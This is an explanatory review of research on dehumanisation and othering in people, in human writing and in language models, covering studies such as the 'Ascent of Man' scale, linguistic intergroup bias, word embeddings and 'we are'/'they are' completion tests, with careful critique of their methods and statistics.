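Harris and Fiske again found the weaker response in a second experiment, reported in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*. This time, some tasks asked participants to guess whether the person in the picture would like a certain food, instead of estimating the person's age. This raised the response to the same groups, which suggests that participants could see a homeless man as someone with tastes of his own but hadn't done so until they were asked.

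### Reduced empathy

People may know that an outsider is in pain and still not be moved by it. In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues scanned football fans' brains while they watched a supporter of their own team or a rival team receive painful shocks. A region that responds to other people's pain was more active when the victim supported the fan's own team. Fans with a stronger response were more likely to help by taking some of the pain themselves. Both victims were obviously human and in the same kind of pain, so the difference is easier to explain by how much the fans cared about each victim than by whether they saw the victim as a person.

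Some researchers have tried to connect such gaps in empathy and help to infrahumanisation. A study after Hurricane Katrina found that Black and Latino participants attributed fewer complex negative emotions, such as grief and remorse, to White victims than to Black and Latino victims. White participants attributed them about equally to Black and White victims. Participants who attributed more of these emotions to the victims were more willing to help. But Bunce and colleagues cite later work by Enock and Over, who found no relation between complex emotions and helping once they had matched the emotions for kindness. People may therefore withhold help from outsiders because they find them less likeable, without seeing them as less human.

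### Open dehumanisation

Subtle tests can't show whether people would openly call another group less than human, so Kteily and colleagues asked them directly. They showed participants the "Ascent of Man" picture, a row of five silhouettes that runs from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. For each group on a list, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how "evolved" the average member was.

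The researchers expected people to openly dehumanise only some groups, and the results supported this. The 172 Americans in the first analysis rated Europeans and Japanese people about as high as Americans, but Arabs 10.6 points lower and Muslims 14.0 points lower. The instructions stated that some people "seem highly evolved" and others no different from lower animals, which might have encouraged such answers. The researchers then gave the scale without any instructions to another 96 Americans, who rated Americans at 91.0 and Muslims at 77.5, almost the same gap as before. Their ratings of Muslims also varied nearly twice as much as their ratings of Americans, so the average probably combines many high ratings with some very low ones.

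People who gave low ratings also tended to want some groups to dominate others. In later studies, open dehumanisation rose after the Boston Marathon bombing and after two men murdered a soldier in Woolwich, London, but scores on the subtle measures did not. Open dehumanisation also predicted support for torture and retaliation, even after the researchers accounted for dislike. Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 war in Gaza. Each group dehumanised the other to a similar, extreme degree, although one side was far more powerful, so a group doesn't need to be dominant to dehumanise its enemies.

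These findings are harder to dismiss than the subtle ones because participants said directly that some people were less evolved. But they may not have meant it literally. They may have dragged the slider towards the ape to insult people they were angry with, and anger would also explain why the ratings fell after attacks. Controlling for dislike helps only if the dislike scale measures that anger. Whatever participants meant, those who gave lower ratings were more likely to support violence.

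### Whether dehumanisation leads to violence

Harriet Over questions the idea that people harm others because they see them as less than human. Animal comparisons are not always hostile. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their flag, and English writers call King Richard I "Lionheart". People also don't always mistreat what they think is less than human. They spend large sums on pets and pandas, for example.

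Over's best examples come from Nazi propaganda. A 1939 text by Hermann Esser calls Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers, which only humans can be. Perpetrators also humiliate their victims and make them watch others die, which would make no sense if they thought the victims were rats. Over argues that such propaganda works by associating a group with bad qualities. The word "louse" suggests that its members are dirty, dangerous, low in status and all the same, but "traitor" and "enemy" can create similar associations without comparing people to animals.

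Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found that the link between dehumanisation and violence depends on the reason for the violence. In their surveys, people who thought sweatshop workers were less able to make plans or to feel love and pain were more willing to support sweatshop labour. They found no such link for violence that people considered deserved, such as capital punishment. In written scenarios, dehumanising descriptions made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but not as punishment for immoral behaviour.

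They reasoned that a victim's suffering is an obstacle to harming them for gain, and that dehumanising the victim removes that obstacle. Dehumanisation would not help someone who wants to punish, because punishment requires a victim who can deserve blame and understand the pain. This would explain why a factory owner might prefer not to think about the workers' feelings, while a lynch mob dwells on its victim's supposed wickedness.

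Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, say that Over attacks an "unrecognizable straw man" of dehumanisation research. They argue that people see others as human to different degrees, and Vaes et al. (2026) add that someone can dehumanise a person without denying them every human ability. On this view, Esser could see Jews as lacking some human qualities while crediting them with a swindler's cunning. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, think that Over exaggerates what the researchers claim but raises questions the field needs to answer.

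Dehumanisation can come in degrees, as the theory's defenders say, but this makes the theory harder to test. A researcher could count a group as dehumanised because people see it as lacking warmth, and ignore the many human vices they attribute to it. The defenders need to specify in advance which qualities matter. *Normative dehumanization and the ordinary concept of a true human* (2023) attempts this by separating the belief that people are not human from the judgement that they fail to be human in a fuller, evaluative sense. In four studies, that judgement differed from dislike and predicted hostility. This may be closer to what propagandists mean when they call a person an animal, but it makes dehumanisation a kind of moral condemnation, which is not far from Over's own view.

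### Mechanisms that could work through text

Some of these mechanisms require only words, and labels are the clearest case. Bandura's participants punished strangers more after hearing a remark about them, and written labels can have a similar effect. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* reports experiments in which participants read about an invented political group described with animal slurs. The slurs made readers more willing to endorse harm because the group seemed more unpleasant, not because it seemed less human. The readers had no earlier experience of the group, so their opinion of it must have come from the text, which a language model could also have written.

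A text can also leave out some emotions, for example by describing refugees as frightened and hungry but never as nostalgic, embarrassed or proud of a daughter's exam results. A researcher could count such omissions, preferably using emotions matched for kindness, as Bunce and colleagues did. But the infrahumanisation studies mostly measured what people already believed about outsiders, so they don't show that reading such a description makes anyone less willing to help.

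A writer can also leave out individuality, for example by giving every homeless man in a story the same addiction and the same regrets. Readers then have no reason to wonder what one of them likes to eat. Harris and Fiske's second experiment suggests that considering this question changes how people respond to a photograph. The effect of raising or omitting it in prose needs a separate test.

Disgust, empathy and moral disengagement require someone who can feel. A football fan can fail to share a rival's pain only if the fan can share pain at all, and people need excuses for harm only if they might feel guilty about it. A person's low rating of Muslims on the "Ascent of Man" scale matters because it goes together with anger and support for violence. A language model can also rate Muslims low, but its rating would not mean the same thing. People who read the model's text, however, can still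 have these feelings. If Rai and colleagues are right, a dehumanising description would be most dangerous when read by someone who stands to gain from harming the people it describes, such as an employer who would save money by paying them less.

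## Studies of how othering appears in human writing

A language model learns about people through text, so it can pick up their habit of othering only if that habit shows in what they write. Insults are the most obvious sign, and developers can filter many of them out. Researchers have also found signs of othering in choices that writers hardly notice, such as whether to use a verb or an adjective, or whether to mention that someone is gay.

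### Abstract words for outsiders' faults

Suppose a man in a queue pushes someone. The linguistic category model, which the psychologists Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler set out in 1988, sorts the possible descriptions into four levels, from concrete to abstract. Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, illustrates them with "hits", "hurts", "hates" and "is aggressive". The push works the same way:

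| Level | Description | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | He pushed someone | One visible act |
| Interpretive action verb | He hurt someone | A kind of act, which could also have been a kick or an insult |
| State verb | He hates someone | A state of mind that nobody can see |
| Adjective | He is aggressive | A lasting trait, with no victim, time or place |

Each step gives less detail about the event and makes a broader claim about the man. The last description doesn't mention the push at all, but it suggests that he will do something similar again.

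Maass and colleagues (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, proposed that people describe the behavior of insiders and outsiders at different levels of abstraction. An outsider who pushes someone would be described as "is aggressive", but an insider as "pushed someone". The pattern reverses for good deeds, so the insider "is generous" and the outsider "gave a man some coins". Two experiments supported this linguistic intergroup bias, one with ready-made descriptions and one with participants' own words.

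To score a longer text, researchers count the words at each level and take a weighted average, which Collins and Boyd (2025), in *Automating the Detection of Linguistic Intergroup Bias Through Computerized Language Analysis*, give in a version with nouns such as "bully" as a fifth level. With the original four levels it is:

abstraction = (1 × descriptive verbs + 2 × interpretive verbs + 3 × state verbs + 4 × adjectives) ÷ total number of these words

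A text with two descriptive verbs and one adjective scores (1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2. A text with one state verb and two adjectives scores (3 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3.67. Researchers have to score good and bad behaviour separately, because abstract wording strengthens both praise and blame. By using these weights, they also assume that the levels are equally far apart, which Collins and Boyd believe nobody has tested.

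People might use this pattern to protect their group's image, or they might use abstract words for whatever behaviour they expect. In Maass's *Linguistic intergroup bias* (1995), 151 northern and southern Italians described behaviour that did or did not fit regional stereotypes. They described expected behaviour more abstractly whether it was good or bad, which favours the second explanation. But in a follow-up, *Linguistic intergroup bias: Evidence for in-group-protective motivation*, the bias was stronger when something threatened the participants' own group, which expectation alone would not predict. Both explanations are probably partly right. Collins and Boyd point out that the wording of a text alone can't show which one applies to it.

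People tend to describe exceptions to a stereotype in concrete terms, but the effect on readers is less certain. In 2007 Geschke and colleagues had people read about a 74-year-old woman who competed in a triathlon. Readers were more impressed by "she works out regularly" than by "she is athletic", the opposite of what we would expect if concrete wording makes an exception easy to dismiss. Collins and Clément (2018), in *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions*, ran a modified version with 133 students and found little difference either way.

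Most of this research uses short descriptions from experiments, and the bias is harder to find in ordinary writing. *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias* (Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues, 2023) examines tweets in which members of the US Congress mentioned one another. Tweets about members of the same party were somewhat warmer than tweets about members of the other party (r = 0.2), but hardly differed in specificity (r = −0.07). The theory predicts vague praise but specific criticism of one's own side, so the two effects could cancel out in an overall comparison. However, about three-quarters of the tweets were positive, so a large bias should still have been visible.

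Li and Hills (2021), in *Language Patterns of Outgroup Prejudice*, found a much clearer pattern in 1.8 million *New York Times* articles. For each of 60 American minority groups, they averaged the pleasantness and concreteness of the words in all the articles that mentioned it. Unlike the four levels above, concreteness here meant how easy something is to perceive, so "dog" is more concrete than "truth". Groups with more pleasant coverage also had more concrete coverage (r = 0.77). Italians had the most pleasant coverage and Iraqis the least. Coverage tended to be more abstract and more negative for groups that Americans in a survey preferred to keep at a distance.

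The correlation across individual articles was only 0.16, so the pattern appears mainly in group averages. Subject matter could explain part of it, because the newspaper mostly mentioned Iraqis in articles about terrorism and international conflict. Li and Hills reply that pleasant topics were not reliably more concrete than unpleasant ones, but they compared only 15 topics, too few to rule out this explanation.

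### "People" and "men" in word embeddings

Verb counts need a theory about which words matter. Word embeddings don't, because they record how every word in a collection is used. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that summarises which other words tend to appear near a given word. Someone who reads that Joe boiled water for tea in a "balak" can guess that a balak is a sort of kettle, and an embedding captures similar evidence over billions of words. To compare two words, researchers treat the lists as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

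similarity(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the length of the arrows. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means the two words' uses are unrelated. In one set of embeddings, "scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 to "researcher", 0.204 to "smart" and 0.036 to "instead".

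In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues showed that word embeddings, which are learned from the statistics of text, reproduce associations that psychologists had measured in people when trained on web text. Some were harmless, such as linking flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness, while others linked men with science and women with the arts. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* cites their point that embeddings can absorb associations that writers only imply.

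Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether people writing on the web treat one sex as the default. They used embeddings trained on 630 billion words from the web to compare 30 words for people, such as "somebody" and "humanity", with words for men and words for women. The words for people were used more like the words for men (d = 0.465, a medium-sized difference). Words for what people are like and what they do were also used more like the words for men, but the difference was smaller.

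Their result on stereotypes is more revealing, and the older test could not have found it. Caliskan's test gives a single score that combines two comparisons:

score = (men–brave − women–brave) − (men–compassionate − women–compassionate)

Each pair of words stands for the similarity between them. These invented similarities show what the score hides:

| | Men–brave | Men–compassionate | Women–brave | Women–compassionate | Score |
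|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes stereotyped | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only women stereotyped | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

When Bailey and colleagues looked at each sex separately, they found that words for men were about equally close to traits that people consider typical of men and of women, while words for women were closer to traits considered typical of women. This is close to the difference between an unmarked group, whose members can have any human trait, and a marked group, whose members are associated with the traits considered typical of that group.

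The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The result held when they removed words such as "he" that can refer to anyone, and words for men were not significantly more common than words for women. But the result doesn't show that any particular writer thinks of women as a special kind of person. "People" and "men" might share contexts partly because both appear often in writing about politics or war. A program that learns from contexts can learn the association whatever its cause.

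Later work also compared combinations of groups. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* sorted traits by both race and gender, and found that 59 per cent were associated with White men and 5 per cent with Black women. Looking at race or gender alone would have hidden how few traits were associated with Black women.

### Dehumanising language in a newspaper

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, tried to measure dehumanisation, which is more severe than othering. They collected almost 94,000 paragraphs about LGBTQ people published in the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2015. They took four components of dehumanisation from the psychological literature: negative evaluation, denial of agency (treating people as unable to control their own actions), disgust, and comparison with vermin.

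Their simplest measure of how a writer evaluates a group was the average pleasantness of the words in a paragraph. This fails on a sentence such as "A violently attacked B", whose words are unpleasant even if the writer sympathises with B. They therefore added a list of verbs with scores for how the writer seems to regard each party. For "attack", the attacker gets −0.6 and the victim 0.23. To measure agency, they counted how often members of a group were the subject of verbs that suggest control, such as "searched" rather than "waited". To measure association with disgust and vermin, they calculated how similar the embedding of a group's name was to the average embedding of words such as "sin" or "cockroaches".

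On the measures of evaluation, coverage of LGBTQ people generally became more positive over the thirty years, but the associations of the word "homosexual" did not. By 2015 the words closest to "gay" included "marriage" and "equality", while those closest to "homosexual" included "pedophilia" and "adultery". Although the two labels can refer to the same people, a model trained on these articles may continue a text differently depending on which label it contains.

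Part of this split may come from editorial policy. By 2013 the newspaper allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation and in quotations or paraphrases. Once reporters stop using a word themselves, the remaining examples come disproportionately from people who still prefer it. The results for agency are also mixed. Over time, the verbs used with LGBTQ people suggested less control, but the words closest to their labels suggested more power.

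These measures can't show what a journalist thinks. The language around "gay" was unusually negative in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, because even a sympathetic report of a murder contains violent words. A 2003 paragraph reporting that only two of seven people at an event clearly supported gay marriage scored as very positive, because "supported" and "marriage" are pleasant words. Negative language also isn't necessarily dehumanising, as psychologists who criticise dehumanisation research would point out.

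Mendelsohn and colleagues kept quotations because they wanted to study the picture the whole newspaper gave. This also makes their approach suitable for studying what a model could learn, because developers don't usually remove a bishop's opinions from an article before training a model on it. The bishop's words therefore affect the model's probabilities as much as the reporter's do.

### What writers leave out

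To check whether any change was specific to LGBTQ people, Mendelsohn and colleagues needed another group for comparison. They had to use "American" because the newspaper used "straight" and "heterosexual", the more natural choices, only when it was discussing LGBTQ people. The newspaper must have written about many heterosexual people over those thirty years, but it almost never described them as heterosexual.

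Reporting bias is the difference between how common something is and how often people write about it. Hardly anyone writes that a politician has two legs, but writers would mention it in most profiles of a politician with one leg. Writers generally leave out what readers will assume, so they tend to mention race or sexuality when it departs from the assumed default. According to Beukeboom, people also use longer sentences to describe behaviour that contradicts a stereotype, and add explanations for it. Even a denial can reveal what the writer expected, since "the professor is not smart" suggests that professors usually are.

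What people write about their own group also depends on how well it is doing. Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Do they mean 'us'?*, collected over 6 million comments that American football fans posted during games, and used a language model to label references to each team in 100,000 of them. The more likely the fans' own team was to win, the less they referred to it. They referred to the opposing team less often than to their own, and did so about as often whatever the state of the game. A collection of such comments therefore contains many references to "us", but a disproportionate share of them come from fans whose team is losing.

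In 2021, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that American political posts on Facebook and Twitter spread further when they referred to the other side. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) found that web text used to train models is more positive about "we" than about "they". It also cites other research that stresses solidarity with one's own side as a driver of online interaction. Under either account, popular posts attract replies and imitations, which may give their style a larger share of the text that developers later collect, although counts of shares don't measure this effect.

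### How a model could learn othering from polite text

Reporting bias could produce othering in a model. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 stories about bus drivers, 100 of them about migrants. Its reporters never write "non-migrant", and they call a driver a migrant in only 50 stories. Of those, 40 are about the driver's origins and 10 are about something else. In the other 50 stories about migrants, which cover traffic, strikes and lottery wins, the reporters just write "bus driver".

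Among all the stories about migrant drivers, the share about their origins is 40 ÷ 100 = 40 per cent. A model can't calculate this share, because half of those stories don't identify the driver as a migrant. It can only learn from the stories that use the label:

P(story about origins | "migrant bus driver") = 40 ÷ 50 = 80 per cent

If the model learns these proportions accurately, four-fifths of its stories about a migrant bus driver will be about the driver's origins, twice the share in the newspaper's coverage of migrants. When the prompt is just "bus driver", the model will write about traffic, strikes and lottery wins. All 1,000 stories could be true and friendly, so removing hostile sentences from the training data would not change the result.

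The linguistic intergroup bias could pass into a model in a similar way. If writers tend to follow "the driver" with "is hard-working" and "the migrant" with "worked a double shift", the model will learn to describe the driver as having a good trait and the migrant as having done a single good act. It can learn this pattern without information about which group the writers belonged to or why they chose those words. Training data come from many kinds of writers, including migrants writing about themselves, and their habits may partly cancel out, so researchers have to test the text that models produce.

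## Sentence-completion tests of "we" and "they" in language models

One simple way to look for othering in a language model is to have it complete a sentence that begins with "We are" or "They are". Hu and colleagues did this with 77 models, and other researchers have since tried it in Chinese and on newer models. Nearly all the base models wrote more favourably after "We are" than after "They are", while most of the tuned models showed a smaller gap or none. The gap is hard to interpret because "they" could refer to a social group such as immigrants, a rival company or objects such as shoes.

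### How the test works

For each model, Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". They discarded very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another, which usually removed 40 to 70 per cent of the raw output. A separate program, trained on tweets, then labelled each sentence's tone as positive, neutral or negative. For example, it labelled a sentence beginning "We are a group of talented young people" as positive and one beginning "They are in the business of collecting a fee" as neutral.

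Fifty-six of the models could continue "We are" or "They are" without any context, but chatbots often couldn't. GPT-4 typically replied that the message looked incomplete, and when the researchers asked chatbots to finish the sentence, they got stock lines such as "We are always ready to assist you". They therefore gave 28 tuned models a random sentence from the web as context, then asked for a sentence beginning "We are" or "They are". The researchers tested seven models both ways.

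The researchers analysed each model's sentences with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome depend on several things at once. For ingroup solidarity, the equation was:

log odds of a positive label = α + β₁ × we + β₂ × word variety + β₃ × length

Here "we" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number, so it is low in repetitive output. The equation includes word variety and sentence length so that differences in output quality aren't mistaken for differences in tone. The odds ratio for ingroup solidarity is e to the power of β₁. A matching equation for negative labels, with "they" as 1 and "we" as 0, gives outgroup hostility.

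Across the 56 models that completed the bare words, the odds ratio was 1.93 for ingroup solidarity and 2.15 for outgroup hostility. By a strict statistical threshold, all but four of these models showed solidarity and all but six showed hostility. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones from the same family, and only very slightly more hostility.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues took human sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text that developers use for training. The figures for these sentences were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. The models therefore roughly matched the pattern in the text they learned from, or perhaps showed a stronger one. Most individual models did not differ significantly from the human figures, but 2,000 sentences may be too few to detect a modest difference. In the supplement to their preprint, Hu and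 colleagues pooled the models and found that both gaps were significantly larger than in the human text.

The direction of the result was broadly the same under ten other ways of labelling tone, but its size depended on context. In one check, the researchers put "We are" or "They are" at the end of a conversation, such as an exchange about the noises dinosaurs made. Solidarity fell in some base models, while hostility remained in all of them and was clearly larger than solidarity. The researchers suspected that hostile remarks in the sample conversations were partly responsible.

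### What an odds ratio of 1.93 means

For solidarity, the paper reports that a "We are" sentence was 93 per cent more likely to be positive. *Are AI models as divided as we are?* (Hu and Kyrychenko, 2024), a summary for general readers, similarly describes base models as "about 70% more likely" to speak negatively about "them". Both phrases overstate the difference because they treat odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

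Suppose 40 per cent of "they" sentences are positive. With an odds ratio of 1.93, the share of positive "we" sentences follows in three steps:

odds for "they" = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

odds for "we" = 1.93 × 0.67 = 1.29

probability for "we" = 1.29 ÷ (1 + 1.29) = 0.56

If about 40 per cent of "they" sentences were positive, about 56 per cent of "we" sentences would be, which is 1.4 times the share. If "we" sentences were really 93 per cent more likely to be positive, the figure would be 77 per cent.

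The actual shares for the 56 models, worked out from the counts in the preprint, were close to this example:

| Tone | "We are" sentences | "They are" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 48% | 32% |
| Neutral | 41% | 46% |
| Negative | 12% | 22% |

(The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) "Outgroup hostility" means only that negative sentences were more common after "They are" than after "We are". Even the "they" sentences were more often positive than negative, so the name is misleading if it suggests that the models mostly wrote unkindly about "them".

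The ratio can also be higher for a model that writes fewer negative "they" sentences. LLaMA-13B, an early model from Meta, had one of the highest hostility ratios, at 7.90, but only 14 per cent of its "they" sentences were negative. OPT-30B, an older Meta model, had a ratio of just 1.87, though 36 per cent of its "they" sentences were negative. LLaMA-13B's ratio was higher because only 2 per cent of its "we" sentences were negative, compared with 22 per cent for OPT-30B.

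### Smaller gaps in tuned models

Tuned models usually had much lower ratios. GPT-4 scored 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility, so it showed almost no difference between "we" and "they". By the same strict threshold, only two of the 28 tuned models showed hostility, both from the Dolly 2.0 family. About a third still showed solidarity. This fits the idea that tuning mainly removes open hostility.

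However, the prompts differed between the two groups of models. Most base models continued a prompt of only two words, while the prompts for the tuned models also had a random web sentence before those words. Gemma-7B-IT, a tuned model from Google, was tested with both versions. Its hostility ratio was 8.66 with the two words alone and 1.27 with the longer prompt, so the prompt alone can produce a difference as large as the one the researchers attribute to tuning.

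Some instruction-tuned models could complete the bare words, which allows a fairer comparison with base models of the same family and size. These tuned models showed less hostility than their base versions but about the same solidarity. Hu and colleagues found that models tuned on people's preferences showed less of both, but they gave those models the longer prompt. Tuning probably reduces the gap, especially for negative sentences, though by less than the difference between the two sets of scores suggests.

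### Training on partisan tweets

If models learn the gap from text, training them on different text should change it. To test this, Hu and colleagues further trained 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. The models learned to predict the next word of the tweets, with no instructions or ratings.

| | Before the tweets | After the tweets |
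|---|---|---|
| Ingroup solidarity | 1.86 | 4.61 |
| Outgroup hostility | 1.83 | 6.50 |

The sentences also became more specific. Before the extra training, the smallest GPT-2 model generated a sentence in which "they" were capable of acting as an agent of change. The version trained on Republican tweets generated "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the version trained on Democratic tweets generated "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters". Other openings, such as "We believe" and "Their way is", gave similar results.

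Next, the researchers retrained the smallest GPT-2 model on edited versions of the tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about "we", half of the negative ones about "they", or half of both made only a small difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the gaps further. Removing all of both kinds lowered solidarity almost to 1 and left both gaps about as small as in the original model, or smaller.

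The experiment is good evidence that training text can cause the gap, because the researchers changed the text and kept the model the same. It supports the commentary *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), which attributes the pattern to biased training data. But the experiment added a small amount of extreme text at the end of training, and most of what a model learns comes earlier, from far more varied writing.

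The editing's success is also unsurprising, because the researchers removed the same kinds of sentence that they later counted in the model's output. The experiment does not show that filtering by tone would affect politer kinds of othering, such as mentioning a bus driver's origins only when the driver is a migrant.

### "We" and "they" in real conversations

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to continue the words "They are". Hu and colleagues therefore looked for sentences with the two openings in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers 25 models. They found about 20,800 such sentences by models and 4,600 by users. The odds ratios for the two collections together were:

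| | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Users were more hostile than the models in both collections, but their solidarity ratio in LMSYS-Chat-1M was lower, at 1.55 compared with 1.92 for the models.

ChatGPT's replies in WildChat had a ratio of 1.71 for solidarity and 1.40 for hostility. These figures are surprisingly high because the replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 had shown no gap in the controlled test. Testing a chatbot with one random sentence may therefore miss a gap that appears in ordinary use.

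One explanation is that users supply the bias. Someone who asks for an angry speech about a rival firm will get negative sentences about "them", and someone who asks for a company slogan will get proud sentences that use "we". Hu and colleagues also suggest that the effects of tuning may weaken over a long conversation. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers counted single sentences without checking what the user had asked for. The conversations also may not be typical of how most people use chatbots.

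### The test in Chinese

*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to Mandarin, which has two written words for "they" where English has one. The default form, 他们, covers men, mixed groups and people whose sex the writer doesn't specify, while 她们 refers only to women. Both are pronounced tāmen, so they differ only in writing. This allows an unusually neat comparison between an unmarked word and a marked one.

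The researchers tested five base models and five tuned ones from seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. They used eight openings, such as "We are", "We usually" and "We believe", with matching versions for each form of "they". They classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative by a vote among three programs. In a sample of 200, the result matched their own labels 83.5 per cent of the time.

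As in English, nearly all the models wrote more positively after "we" and more negatively after "they". But many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, especially for tuned models. If 40 per cent of "they" sentences were positive, a ratio of 1.2 would mean about 44 per cent of "we" sentences were, a difference a reader would be unlikely to notice. Base models differed more in how often they were negative about "they" than in how often they were positive about "we".

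Liu and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective API, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to drive someone out of a discussion. Sentences about "they" scored higher than sentences about "we" in nearly every model, typically by 0.01 to 0.04. This gap persisted in tuned models, even when they showed little difference in tone. In several models, most clearly the base models, the feminine form also scored higher than the default form.

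The toxicity results suggest that a model can seem fair by one measure and not by another, but they don't show that tuned models are abusive about outsiders. A gap of 0.04 is small, and the same average could come from a few vile sentences or many slightly ruder ones. The scoring program could also be reacting to the feminine pronoun itself.

Some of the example completions are also hard to interpret because they report a prejudice without saying that it is true. In English translation, one base model wrote that "they" are "often seen as" thieves or swindlers, and another wrote that women are "often labeled" as bad women. Either sentence could come from a writer who shares the prejudice or from one who is about to criticise it.

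### Giving "they" a name

Liu and colleagues also tested openings that named a group, such as "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". They replaced X with 240 groups that matter in Chinese society, including Tibetans, people from Shanghai, Buddhists, doctoral graduates and people with depression. For this part they focused on one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base.

The gaps in tone were largest for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, with odds ratios typically above 1.4. For ethnic groups within China, the ratios were near 1 or reversed. The finding for education is unclear because it has the same pattern in the results section but is listed in the discussion among the categories with the strongest bias. For sexual orientation, toxicity was higher when the model wrote as a member of the group than when it wrote about "them".

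Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have protected some categories more than others, but that is an odd explanation for a base model, which hasn't been tuned. The difference more likely comes from the training text. Chinese websites may discuss foreign nationalities more harshly than they do China's own ethnic groups, or developers may have filtered the text before training.

Hu and colleagues had tried a smaller version of this in English. They gave the smallest GPT-2 model openings such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The gaps between the "we" and "they" completions were similar to those without a named group.

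These checks partly answer the objection that "they" doesn't specify who it refers to. Women are the subject of both openings, so the difference comes from whether they are described in the first or third person, not from a comparison with another group. Bias against women usually means writing worse things about women than about men, which this difference doesn't show. A model could have a large gap between "we" and "they" for every group and still treat all the groups alike.

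The Chinese study also ended with an analysis of real conversations, and found the reverse of the English pattern. In 4,079 Chinese sentences from WildChat, users wrote about "we" and "they" in much the same tone, while the models' replies showed clear solidarity and hostility. Only 493 of the sentences came from users, so the figures for users are imprecise, and the models were versions of ChatGPT rather than Chinese models. The result still weakens the argument that chatbots show a gap only because their users do, and the assumption that users are generally more hostile than the models.

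### Tests on newer models

The 77 models in the original study range from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to models from early 2024. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five newer models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Grok-3.0, Gemma-2.0 and Llama-3.1. They concluded that the pattern was still there, but they used a different measure, in which GPT-4.1 rated each "We are" sentence for solidarity and each "They are" sentence for hostility on a scale from 0 to 100.

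GPT-4.1's own sentences averaged 84.8 for solidarity and 45.2 for hostility, while Llama-3.1's averaged 53.1 and 63.6. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because no point on the 0–100 scale means that "we" and "they" get the same treatment, as an odds ratio of 1 does. The ratings also differed from human ratings by an average of 12.6 points. The paper is inconsistent about where hostility begins. It names DeepSeek-3.1 as the only model without hostility, but DeepSeek's hostility score of 60.5 was higher than GPT-4.1's.

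Prama and colleagues compared the sentences more directly by scoring their words with a dictionary that rates happiness from 1 to 9. "They" sentences averaged 0.47 points lower than "we" sentences. Words that appeared only in "we" sentences included "equity" and "reproductive", while "hypocrites" appeared only in "they" sentences. These words are typical of American politics, so the comparison may include sentences that the models wrote in the political roles used elsewhere in the study.

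When the models were given no role to play, the words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely", "gorgeous", "shiny" and "multicolored". These words don't seem hostile, or even to describe people rather than objects.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in longer continuations while looking for its source inside models, but it used GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models' age matters less for conclusions about base models, because developers still begin by training a model to predict human text. It matters more for chatbots, because developers change the tuning with every release, so GPT-4's near-perfect balance in a 2024 test is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

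### What the gap measures

Advertisements often begin with "We are", and firms, schools and charities use the phrase to describe themselves favorably on their websites. A base model trained on such pages should write positive "we" sentences even if its training data contained no hostility toward outsiders. None of these studies measured how many web sentences with this opening are self-promotion, so it is unclear how much of the gap self-promotion explains.

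There are signs that differences in wording and subject matter explain some of the results. After Hu and colleagues discarded sentences that repeated one another, more of the "they" sentences remained for most base models (usually 40 to 50 per cent, against 30 to 40 per cent for "we"), so the "we" sentences were evidently more formulaic. The two kinds of sentence also differed in subject matter. When the researchers sorted the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and accounted for topic in comparing "we" with "they", 44 models still showed solidarity, but only 37 showed hostility.

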